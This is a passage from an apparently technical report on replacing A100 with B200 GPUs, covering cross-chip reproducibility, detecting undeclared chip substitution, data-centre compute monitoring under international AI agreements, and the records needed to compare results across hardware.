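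It is also unclear whether chips from different manufacturers can be made to agree exactly. Cooper and colleagues expect their approach to apply to any chip with correct IEEE 754 arithmetic, but different manufacturers' chips also need different compilers and libraries. They tested only NVIDIA chips, as did Arun, Badash, Srivastava and their colleagues. RepOps has been demonstrated on an ordinary processor, which is a step towards wider agreement but doesn't show that an AMD GPU or a TPU would match.

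Exact agreement is even harder to achieve with short number formats. Hawkeye's FP8 tests do not extend to Blackwell, and none of these methods covers FP4. Calculating in FP32 could make two chips agree with each other without reproducing what the model does in FP8. For example, the largest Evo 2 model, described earlier, worked only with the H100's coarse FP8 arithmetic, so more precise FP32 kernels might make every chip return the same wrong predictions.

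Large models run on several chips at once. Each chip computes part of a result, and the system then adds the parts over a network in an order that can depend on the number of chips and how they are connected. Cooper and colleagues used one GPU per run, and RepOps supports only one. Arun and colleagues suggest fixing the order of these additions too, but have not built this. *EigenAI* reports identical output with different numbers of GPUs, though only within one architecture.

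A laboratory with both A100s and B200s can test whether the two chips agree exactly by creating the input numbers once, running the same fixed kernels on both and comparing hashes of the outputs. If the multiplications match but the whole model's logits do not, it can compare each operation's output in turn until it finds the first difference.

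## How can an undeclared change of chip be detected?

An auditor who keeps a separate tolerance for each chip, or who imitates the provider's chip in software, has to know which chip the provider used. The provider's declaration may be wrong. A dishonest provider might charge for B200s and run the work on A100s, and an honest provider's software might move a job overnight to spare machines that use a different chip and not record the move.

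The methods a verifier can use to detect an undeclared change of chip depend on what it can access. Some methods identify only the type of chip, while others identify an individual chip or a configuration, which is the chip together with its number format and kernels.

| What the verifier can reach | Method | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | border inputs, patterns in the logits | a configuration |
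| Its own programs on the chip | timed challenge | a minimum speed |
| Its own programs on the chip | map of memory delays | a chip type |
| Its own programs on the chip | fingerprint of manufacturing differences | an individual unit |
| The chip's signed statement | attestation | an individual unit and its firmware |
| The machine itself | serial numbers, seals, component certificates | individual parts |

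### Inputs that two chips answer differently

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, try to recognise a provider's hardware from a model's outputs alone. Their methods test for a change of chip or software, unlike the tolerance checks described earlier, which test for a change of model.

One method uses border inputs, which lie so close to the boundary between two answers that the cross-chip shift determines which answer the model gives. A verifier with access to chips A and B can make a border input for an image-labeling model as follows.

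1. It runs the model on both chips with an ordinary image. Suppose both label the image "cat".
2. It calculates the loss L(A's scores, B's label) + L(B's scores, A's label), where L measures how badly a set of scores fits a label.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then rounds them to whole numbers so that the result is still a valid image file. At first, this moves the image away from "cat" on both chips.
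4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two chips give different labels.

The verifier then sends the image to the provider and needs only the label in return. Each image distinguishes one pair of configurations, so telling 16 configurations apart involves 120 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found border images that separated an A100 from an RTX 8000, a chip of the Turing generation, in five of seven number formats. The search for such inputs was unstable for language models, because a verifier can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can change a prompt only by replacing whole tokens. The search also needed too much memory for large models.

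### Patterns in the bits of the logits

For language models, the other method works better. It requires the provider to return many logits for each token.

1. The verifier asks the model to continue a list of random words. This tends to produce logits that are close together.
2. It keeps the 256 highest logits for each token.
3. It splits each logit, stored in FP32, into its sign, exponent and fraction, and treats each part as a whole number. For example, 20.5 becomes 0, 131 and 2,359,296.
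4. It combines the numbers from four responses into one sample and trains a classifier on samples from every configuration that it wants to recognise.
5. It sends the same kind of prompt to the provider and classifies the response.

Training takes about 60,000 tokens per configuration, which costs $3 at $0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a price Zhang and colleagues treat as an upper limit for most services. The table gives the results when the verifier knows the model and can run it on every candidate chip.

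| Chips | What else varied | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000, L40S | FP16 or BF16, three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| L40, A40 (with SGLang) | FP16 or BF16, two attention kernels, two ways of dividing the work | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| MI300X, H100, L40, A40 | FP16 or BF16 | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| Amazon Inferentia, MI300X, H100 | FP16 or BF16 | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |

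The 83.9% average combines perfect accuracy on the nine BF16 configurations with only 64 to 74% on the nine FP16 configurations. Every mistake confused one FP16 configuration with another. The published results don't show whether the classifier got the chip wrong or only the attention kernel. BF16 may be easier to classify because its rounding steps are eight times as coarse, so adding numbers in a different order changes the result more. But that would not explain why accuracy on the FP16 configurations was also at least 95% in the SGLang test.

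The classifier probably distinguishes kernels as well as chips, because it could often tell the A100 from the L40S even though Khattak and Mikaitis found the same 16-bit arithmetic in both. A library update could therefore look like a change of chip. But not every update changes the outputs. On an RTX 8000, Zhang and colleagues found no difference in one image model's outputs between versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

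Accuracy was much lower when the classifier had not seen the model during training. Zhang and colleagues trained it on some language models and tested it on others, using four number formats. Average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. This test didn't involve different chips, so it doesn't show whether a verifier could recognise the chip running a secret model.

The verifier also has to match the provider's batch size or collect training samples for each common size. A provider that wants to hide its hardware can randomly flip some bits in the logits before returning them, or stop returning logits.

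### Chips with the same arithmetic

Neither method could distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which are both Turing-generation chips and produced the same results. If two chips return the same bits for every input, no classifier can distinguish them, however many samples it has.

Outputs give only limited evidence of a move between H100s and B200s in a 16-bit format. The two chips' matrix units use the same 16-bit arithmetic, so any difference in matrix products must come from the kernels. A provider could remove that difference by writing kernels that use an older instruction, which both chips accept, in the same order on both. Zhang and colleagues tested the H100 but not the B200.

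A verifier who can run a program on the chip could test its FP8 arithmetic. For example, the program could add 1 × 1 and 1/128 × 1/256, which sum to about 1.00003. The H100's FP8 unit drops the small product and returns 1, while the B200's keeps it. A provider passing off an H100 as a B200 could still pass this test by using the H100's FP16 unit, which would also return 1.00003. A test that adds 32 products could reveal this, because the FP16 route adds them in two groups instead of one. The provider could still calculate the expected answers in software, but this would take longer, so the verifier should also set a deadline.

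### Challenges with a deadline

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a timed challenge for the A100. The verifier sends random numbers, and a program on the chip uses them to calculate a checksum of its own code while keeping all the cores busy. The verifier accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives on time.

In 100 runs, the calculation took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and expect about 0.5% false alarms. When they added one idle instruction to the program's loop of 428 instructions, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds and the shortest time was 0.4966, so every run exceeded the limit.

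SAGE uses a response deadline to detect altered code and assumes that the verifier already knows the chip model. A similar challenge could detect a slower chip, but it wouldn't identify the model, because the operator of a faster chip can delay the response. A BF16 challenge that keeps a B200 busy for one second would take a single A100 about seven seconds, but an operator could easily pass off a B200 as an A100 by responding later. The challenge also has to be hard to split across chips, or several A100s could together finish it as quickly as a B200.

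A memory challenge could work in a similar way. The verifier would send a seed, which the chip would use to fill 170 gigabytes of memory with numbers that each depend on earlier ones. The verifier would then ask for numbers at random positions and allow only a short time for each. An A100 with 80 gigabytes couldn't hold them all and would have to recalculate some or fetch them from elsewhere. A provider might still pass by linking several A100s, and a chip with more memory than declared would also pass. Ivanov and colleagues did not test such a challenge.

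### A map of memory delays

The time each core takes to read each part of memory depends on the chip's layout. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured these delays on five rented GPUs, using a program that any customer can run.

| Chip | Cores | Groups of cores | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | none | none |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 clock cycles |
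| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 clock cycles |

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. A core took 278 cycles to read from memory on its own side and 308 from the other. A provider that passed off a V100 as a B200 would have to imitate this pattern as well as report a false name. The patterns distinguish these three chips, but Alpay and Alpay tested only one of each. They did not test an H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200 and may have a similar pattern.

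They also tested whether such a map stays stable by running an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours while the program took 358 measurements. The typical variation for a core was 0.09 cycles, far less than the 30-cycle delay in the B200. The median temperature was 62°C, but they did not deliberately vary it, and six hours is short compared with the years a chip may spend in a data centre.

Alpay and Alpay also present the map as a fingerprint of an individual chip. In their test, a classifier correctly identified which of two chips the measurements came from for every core. But the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so the test doesn't show that the map can tell two B200s apart.

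### Fingerprints of individual chips

Manufacturing leaves small differences in speed between chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) measures these differences by having a chip's cores all try to increase a shared counter at once. The order in which the cores reach the counter varies between chips. The verifier supplies a seed that sets random delays, so the provider cannot replay an old answer.

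The experiment used 24 rented H200s and two seeds, with ten runs for each combination of chip and seed, or 480 runs in total. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. Eight runs from each combination were registered, and the other two were used to test whether they could be matched to the correct chip. A single run was matched correctly in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

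These figures measure how often the closest of the 24 registered chips was the right one. An unregistered substitute would also have a closest match, so to reject it, the verifier needs a limit on how far a fingerprint may lie from the registered ones. Fingerprints from the same chip occasionally differed a lot, so a strict limit would also reject some genuine chips. Tee and Happel do not report error rates for such a limit. They expect that distinguishing more chips would take more runs.

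It is also unclear how long a fingerprint remains valid. Tee and Happel list as an open question whether it changes with time, temperature, transport and power cycles. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence over a longer period, though not for data-centre chips. The researchers timed the graphics processors of more than 2,500 volunteers' devices through a web browser and collected about 371,000 fingerprints over several months. Adding these timings to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. Some information about the device therefore lasted, but the method also used other features, such as the browser version, so the result does not show that a timing fingerprint alone would identify a chip after several months.

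### The chip's signed statement

Attestation identifies a chip by a secret key inside it rather than by its speed. NVIDIA introduced this form of attestation with the Hopper generation, so a laboratory that replaces A100s with B200s gains this check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on an H100.

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for it.
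2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the report key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The chip signs a report with 64 records. Each contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The report also gives the versions of the driver and firmware.
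5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip isn't in the expected state.

On Blackwell servers, the verifier combines the GPU's report with a signed statement about the software on the server's CPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

NVIDIA's reference values show whether a chip is genuine and runs known firmware, but not whether it is the chip the provider declared. To check that, the verifier needs its own list of approved devices and firmware versions. The design that *EnclaveX* (2026) follows allows for such a list, because a verifier can judge the evidence by its own policy as well as by outside reference values. The table shows how the two checks respond to different events.

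| Event | NVIDIA's reference values | The verifier's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firmware update | passes once NVIDIA has published the new values | fails until the verifier adds the new version |
| Honest replacement by a new chip | passes | fails until the verifier adds the new device |
| Secret replacement by another genuine chip | passes | fails |
| Altered firmware | fails | fails |

An honest firmware update fails the check because it changes the hash. The verifier cannot accept small differences between hashes, because the distance between two hashes doesn't measure how much the firmware changed. An honest replacement fails because the new chip has a different secret key, even if it is the same model. The verifier cannot distinguish a declared replacement from a secret one using only its list. It can tell them apart only if the provider reports each replacement when it happens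 and the verifier confirms it before adding the new chip to the list.

The verifier should also record the certificate of the key burned into the chip rather than the key that signs reports. The report key depends on the firmware, so a firmware update can change it even when the chip is the same.

Attestation has known weaknesses. Researchers have found flaws in the processor protections it depends on, and an attacker with physical access might be able to extract a chip's keys.

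### Inspecting the machine

An inspector who can enter the building can compare the serial numbers on the chips and servers with a list. A serial number is meant to identify one unit, but someone could move a label to another part, and the server's software could report a false number.

A numbered seal across a server's case shows whether someone has opened the case, but not what they changed. The seal breaks whether a technician replaces a broken fan or someone secretly replaces a chip. The inspector therefore has to watch the repair, or check the parts afterwards and apply a new seal.

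A component certificate, which is a signed list of the parts in a server and their serial numbers, makes repairs easier to track. After a repair, the responsible organisation signs an additional entry that names the old part, the new part and the date. If the inspector finds a chip with no matching entry, somebody has installed it without declaring the change. The list is only as reliable as the organisation that signs it. It would be harder to falsify if each entry also included the chip's attestation certificate, which, unlike a label, cannot be moved to another chip.

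*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems, along with checking that a chip's scanned layout matches its published design. That check matters if the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer. The paper also proposes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. A technician may know about a replacement that was never recorded.

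### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if substitutions are rare. Suppose a provider secretly uses another chip in 1% of 10,000 sessions. A test that detects 95% of these substitutions and wrongly flags 2% of honest sessions would flag, on average, 95 substituted sessions and 198 honest ones.

| Sessions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted chip | 100 | 95 |
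| Declared chip | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are real. In general, if c is the share of substituted sessions, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

cd / (cd + (1 − c)a)

These error rates are realistic for the best output tests. In a version of the SGLang experiment that tested only for the chip in use, the classifier correctly identified 99.0% of the A40 samples and 97.9% of the L40 samples. A verifier checking for A40s in place of declared L40s would thus detect 99.0% of substitutions and falsely flag 2.1% of honest sessions. If 1% of sessions were substituted, 32% of its alarms would again be real. The higher detection rate barely changes this share because most of the alarms come from honest sessions.

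Testing the 293 suspicious sessions again would help much more. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags about 90 of the 95 real substitutions and 4 of the 198 false alarms. About 96% of the sessions flagged twice are real substitutions, but the two tests together miss about 10 of the 100 substitutions, up from 5 with the first test alone.

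But the mistakes are often not independent. If an honest provider has updated its libraries, a test based on logits may fail every time the verifier repeats it. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as the chip's certificate.

### Which methods to combine

Attestation and output tests complement each other. A provider could keep one genuine B200 to answer every attestation request and run its customers' work on A100s. The signed report would be correct, but it would describe a chip that did none of that work. Output tests examine the work, but a software update can look like a change of chip. When both are used, a provider hiding a change of chip would have to make both the signed report and the outputs match its declaration.

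Attestation can also link a workload to a specific chip. In the Blackwell set-up, the GPU releases the keys for an encrypted session only after the verifier has checked its attestation report. A customer who sends prompts only through that session knows that the attested machine received them. This method doesn't work if the provider's chips don't support it or the provider refuses to turn it on.

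For older chips such as the A100, the verifier could combine a fingerprint with seals and a component certificate. A broken seal would show that someone may have replaced a chip, and the fingerprint would help the inspector decide whether they did. Tee and Happel's results are for H200s, so the verifier would first have to test their method on A100s and measure how much the fingerprints change over time.

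A provider could also deceive a remote verifier by forwarding a fingerprint challenge to the registered chip in another building. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond comes from at most 100 kilometres away. Alpay and Alpay used this limit to place their B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre. However, the calculation on the chip has to take a predictable time. Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds, and a provider that made it just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 kilometres.

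## What happens to data-centre monitoring when the chips are replaced?

Inspectors under an international agreement may never see a model's outputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that they first locate the chips and then look for evidence that no one is using them for a large training run. Baker and colleagues propose bookkeeping in which the declared workloads must account for nearly all the computing a data centre did. Neither system is in force. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical checks until that research makes substantial progress.

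The table lists what inspectors would measure and how new chips affect it.

| Measurement | What it would show | What changes with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | that the declared chips are present, and no others | every identifier, and usually the number of chips |
| Chip-hours | how much computing the site could have done | the operations in each chip-hour |
| Power draw | how much computing took place, and of what kind | the watts per chip, the operations per joule and the rhythm of the load |
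| Network traffic | whether chips are training a model together | the speed of the links and the time between exchanges |
| Memory use | what kind of workload is running | the memory per chip, from 80 GB on the larger A100 to 192 GB on the B200 |

### The same power, nearly three times the computing

Suppose a site has one megawatt for its chips, not counting cooling or other equipment. At the data-sheet ratings given earlier, that can power 2,500 A100s at 400 watts each or 1,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each. The table gives their combined peak speed in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations per second). The last column shows how long a site with 100 megawatts would take to perform 10²⁶ operations if its chips reached 40% of their peak speed. Until January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that size.

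| Chip and format | Chips per megawatt | Peak speed per megawatt (exaFLOP/s) | Days for 10²⁶ operations at 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 2,500 | 0.78 | 37 |
| B200, BF16 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 13 |
| B200, FP8 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B200, FP4 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 3 |

The power meter reads one megawatt before and after the replacement, although BF16 capacity rises by a factor of 2.9. The chip count is even more misleading, because it falls from 2,500 to 1,000.

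Any rule that counts chips becomes looser with each generation because newer chips are faster. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres that have only a few AI chips, though they warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. A site with 5,000 A100s has a peak speed of 1.6 exaFLOP/s in BF16, while one with 5,000 B200s has 11.3 exaFLOP/s.

Their proposed limit on network traffic has the same weakness. Chips within a small group, or pod, of perhaps 128 could exchange data quickly, but the links between pods would be too slow to share training updates. With B200s, each pod could do seven times as much training on its own. To keep a pod's capacity constant, the inspectors would have to cut it to about 18 chips. Its combined memory would then fall from 10.2 to 3.5 terabytes, which could stop the operator from running the largest models, even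 for permitted uses.

A chip-equivalent unit solves part of the problem by expressing every chip as a multiple of a reference chip. In BF16, one B200 counts as 7.2 A100s, so the new site has about 7,200 A100-equivalents instead of 2,500. But the multiple depends on the number format. If the A100 stays in BF16, the multiple rises to 14.4 when the B200 uses FP8 and 28.8 when it uses FP4. The agreement would have to specify a format, or rate each chip by the fastest format that is useful for the restricted activity.

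Limits on total operations raise a different problem. A plain count treats operations in every number format the same, as with the evaluation budgets described earlier. That is reasonable if training in FP8 produces as capable a model as training in BF16. If coarser rounding makes each operation less useful, the count overstates the FP8 run. Weighting operations by their number of bits would correct for that, but a developer who learned to train just as well in FP4 could then do four times as much training as in BF16 under the same limit.

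### Estimating operations from power

Baker and colleagues describe a way to estimate total computation from electricity use. The verifier measures the energy the chips consume and multiplies it by the number of operations they perform per joule, a figure that varies greatly even on one chip.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an A100 for matrix multiplications in five number formats. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, so one joule could power between 51 billion and 1.27 trillion operations. The energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5 when only the format changed, and by a factor of 1.9 when only the values being multiplied changed.

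These measurements give an upper bound on how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the bound was 116% of what the chip could have done in its declared format over the same period. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format, such as INT8 when the operator has declared FP16. An actual schedule might not reach the bound, but one constructed for the study hid at least 41%. When the verifier had much more information and could repeat the declared work under the observed conditions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

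These percentages apply to the A100. The B200 has formats that the A100 lacks, so a verifier would have to measure its energy per operation and its idle power before calculating a new bound.

### Chip-hours and an outdated speed

Baker and colleagues also suggest counting the hours for which chips are active and checking how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

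Suppose an operator declares a job of 10²⁴ operations, and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation. The job should then take 2.23 million chip-hours on A100s but only 0.31 million on B200s. If the operator moves to B200s and the verifier keeps using the A100's speed, the verifier would wrongly attribute up to 1.92 million extra B200-hours to the declared job, enough for six more jobs of the same size.

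The formula can also make an honest operator look guilty, because software for a new chip may be poorly tuned at first. If the job reaches only 25% utilisation on the B200s, it takes 0.49 million chip-hours, about 185,000 of which look undeclared. Baker and colleagues propose estimating utilisation from similar jobs on similar machines and helping operators to reach that level, but there may be few similar machines to compare with when a chip is newly released.

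### How a new chip changes the signs of training

When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The power drawn by inference also varies, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes that variation as random rather than scheduled.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could learn to recognise such patterns during a period of temporary access.

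1. The operator lets the inspectors read the code while selected jobs run.
2. The inspectors record the power draw and label each recording with the job that produced it.
3. They use the labelled recordings to set a baseline for permitted work, or to train a classifier that separates permitted from prohibited work.
4. They give up access to the code and compare later measurements with the baseline or run them through the classifier.

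After the chips are replaced, the labels on the old recordings are still correct, but the same measurement may mean something different on the new chips. A reading of 390 watts is close to full load on an A100 but less than half load on a B200. Changing the number format changes how much power the same calculation draws and how long it takes. In training, power dips briefly during the step that updates the model's weights because the chip is waiting for its memory, so faster memory should shorten the dip.

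A new chip can also change how often a training run's power draw rises and falls. A training cycle on A100s might take one second, with 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 of communication. If B200s compute 7.2 times as fast over the same network, the cycle takes 0.4 seconds and repeats 2.5 times a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, so their method would need a wider range to be sure of finding this one. A meter that averaged its readings over 0.4 seconds would erase the cycle. However, an operator with faster chips might train a larger model, which would lengthen the cycle again.

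Their method tracks a rhythm as it drifts and needs no labelled examples of training. On simulated five-minute power readings from a data centre, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with 1% false alarms. But the detection threshold depends on the site's power use when no training is running. On real A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that the chip's power control produced a power cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied. A verifier could list such cycles for each site and ignore them, but would need a new list whenever the chips were replaced. An operator who knew the list could also slow a training run until its rhythm matched one of the ignored cycles.

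### Classifiers on a chip they have not seen

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a classifier works on new hardware. The test used 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models from four generations. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine of the chip's built-in counters, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

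They then trained the classifier on recordings from eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model and using workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which they report 99.8% in one place and 99.4% in another. The classifier may work on unfamiliar chips partly because the step that separates training workloads from inference relies on patterns over time and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use.

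This is encouraging, but it was an easier test than a new generation of chips would be. When the B200 was left out, the training data still included two consumer chips from the same generation, Blackwell. The RTX 4050, a laptop chip, was the only model tested with no other chip from its generation in the training data, and that data included both older and newer generations. The results also depended on which chips were used for training. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, while those trained on one data-centre model scored above 90% on the other data-centre models.

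A site with 1,000 B200s produces 120,000 half-minute recordings an hour. Even at 99.4 to 99.8% accuracy, the classifier would mislabel 240 to 720 of them.

The counters also have to be trustworthy, because the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that the classifier was not trained on. They used only one chip and say it remains to be shown whether the method works on other hardware.

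### Recording a new baseline

An inspector can record permitted work on the operator's own machines and flag anything unfamiliar, which avoids having to move a classifier from one chip to another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The detector learned only from idle periods and inference, but it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

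This method needs new recordings whenever the chips change. Kimpson did not test a replacement, but his experiments with incomplete recordings suggest what could go wrong. A detector trained only on recordings of text generation was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Ordinary work on a new chip could look just as unfamiliar, though the resulting false alarms would be obvious.

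Results were worse when Kimpson added idle recordings only to the data that set the alarm threshold, and not to the data from which the detector learned. The threshold rose enough to stop alarms during idle periods, but the detector then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test. An inspector who responded to false alarms from new B200s by only raising the threshold could make the same mistake. The inspector can check for it by running a known training job. The working detector flagged all recordings of such jobs, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

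A new baseline also gives a dishonest operator another chance to interfere. Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the threshold, and the detector stopped flagging one kind of hidden training altogether. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a check with a known job would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore have to know what is running during every new recording session, which again requires access to the code.

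### What happens to the old chips?

A retired A100 still works. If an operator replaces 2,500 A100s with 1,000 B200s and secretly sets up the old chips elsewhere, it has 3.03 exaFLOP/s in BF16, about 35% more than it has declared.

Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips by their unique identifiers and installing cameras to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. For movements in and out of the building, they propose a portal that both sides monitor. Their precedent is the inspection rules of START, the treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited strategic nuclear weapons. They also propose a chain of custody, in which companies document each transfer of a chip or its components.

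An agreement could combine these measures into a procedure for replacements.

1. The operator announces the replacement and lists the identifiers of the old and new chips.
2. Inspectors check the new chips at the portal and add them to the inventory.
3. They check each old chip as it leaves, and keep its entry open until it reaches another monitored site or they have seen its destruction.
4. They update the site's capacity and make new baseline recordings.

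The seals and signed statements from the chips described earlier could make the identity checks harder to cheat. A limit on total capacity requires the third step, because an inventory of the new building doesn't cover the old chips.

### Costs and secrets

Operators could object that they replace chips too often for this to be practical. Each replacement would require inspections, new measurements and perhaps another look at their code. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that code is particularly sensitive, and that if states come to need such verification, it could be as secret as the location of nuclear weapons.

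Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on a small cluster that both sides trust instead. The cluster would run the declared workloads on hardware similar enough to the operator's and report only the information that the inspectors need. It would need new chips whenever the operator upgraded, and the method could fail if someone had secretly altered the hardware. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the operator could calculate the expected power pattern from a model of the workload, though the prediction would need testing on the new chip.

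Other measures reveal less. Inspectors can check the network limits between pods without reading code, as long as they adjust the size of the pods. For measuring devices, Baker and colleagues draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to confirm that they record nothing else.

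The cost also depends on where the meters are. A few meters on the building's supply can stay in place when the servers change, but they also measure cooling and other equipment. Sensors on individual chips are more precise, but a site may need thousands of them. Baker and colleagues note that fitting them may require changes to the server's design, and operators might have to repeat that work with every new server model.

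Upgrades can also help the inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that existing chips may be too insecure for built-in checks, so replacing them is an opportunity to install chips that support such checks. Making new baselines would take less work if one set of recordings could serve every chip of the same model. Kimpson used a single H200, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, so researchers would first have to test whether a baseline from one chip works on another of the same model.

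## Which records keep results comparable across a replacement?

Once the laboratory's A100s are gone, it can no longer repeat old tests on them and can compare its B200 results only with the records it saved. A score alone is of little use because it doesn't show which answers changed or why.

### What to save before the old chips leave

To rebuild an old test, the laboratory needs the chip's exact model, the number of chips, the firmware and driver, the software versions, the number format, the batch settings and the seeds. "H100" is not exact enough, because the version that Cooper and colleagues tested has 114 cores, another has 132, and some kernels split their sums according to the number of cores.

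Batch settings can affect results even in FP32. Cooper and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix library changed the bits of a request's result on the A100 and H100 at every tested batch size above one. If the engine groups requests itself, the log should include the maximum batch size and the number of simultaneous requests.

Version numbers are useful only while somebody can still obtain the software. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, and 44 of them had gone six months without a change to their main code. A safer record is the software itself, saved in a container, which packages a program with its libraries. A container normally leaves out the driver and firmware, so the laboratory has to record those separately.

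The records should also include the kernel settings that autotuning selected, since a new search may select others. In Cooper and colleagues' search, the 72 candidates for small batches produced only four distinct outputs. The split factor was the main setting that changed the output bits, so it is the most important one to record. This held for kernels with a fixed order of addition, and other libraries may have more settings that affect the output.

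*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* includes a short record of the chip, the seed, the package versions and the hashes of some input files. It also lists what may differ in a repeat run, including the scores from an outside model that graded the text, because that model's maker does not guarantee identical outputs. A laboratory that saves the answers produced on the old chip can have the same grader score the old and new answers together, so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for an effect of the new chip.

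Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, help explain why two answers differ. With the tokens and log-probabilities from both runs, the laboratory can find the first token that differs and check the decision margin there, which is the difference between the top two log-probabilities at a temperature of 1. A margin of 0.05 nats is consistent with a rounding difference, while a margin of 4 nats suggests a different prompt, a different model or a fault.

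Saving the top five candidate tokens takes about 40 bytes per position, with four bytes for each token ID and four for each log-probability, so a test with 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each needs about 40 megabytes. For the same test, saving every logit in FP32 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size of Llama 3.2's, would take about 513 gigabytes.

Arithmetic test vectors are small calculations with known results, such as the FP16 dot product that gives 0 on an A100 and 0.00195 on a B200. They can show which kind of matrix unit was used. The record should include the instruction, because an H100 can process FP8 numbers in two ways. Larger test multiplications can also reveal a change of kernel. Cooper and colleagues generated the inputs for these multiplications on a CPU from a fixed seed, so that every GPU received the same bits. Saving the numbers themselves is safer for a record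 meant to last years, since a later library may generate different ones from the same seed.

For tests with time limits, the laboratory needs separate records of how long the model and its tools take. Inspectors need the original power readings, labelled with the job that was running, because averaging can erase the power cycles that inspectors look for. Device identities and replacement dates link each result to a chip. Without the dates, nobody can tell whether a drop in scores in March began before or after the chips were replaced.

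### Why the inputs belong in the record

In the runs by Cooper and colleagues described earlier, the date in Llama-3.2's prompt template caused up to 37.6% of problems to appear to diverge between chips, more than 70 times the largest difference that remained between chips in FP32. A laboratory could make the same mistake by testing the model on A100s on Monday and on B200s on Tuesday. If it logged only the questions, the inputs would look identical even though the date in the prompt had changed.

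Repeating the test on the old chip does not always reveal the mistake. If both A100 runs take place on Monday, their results match, and the B200 appears to cause the difference. If one of them takes place after midnight, the two A100 results differ, which looks like ordinary noise. The other two models that Cooper and colleagues tested have no date in their templates, so a laboratory could also wrongly conclude that Llama is unusually sensitive to hardware.

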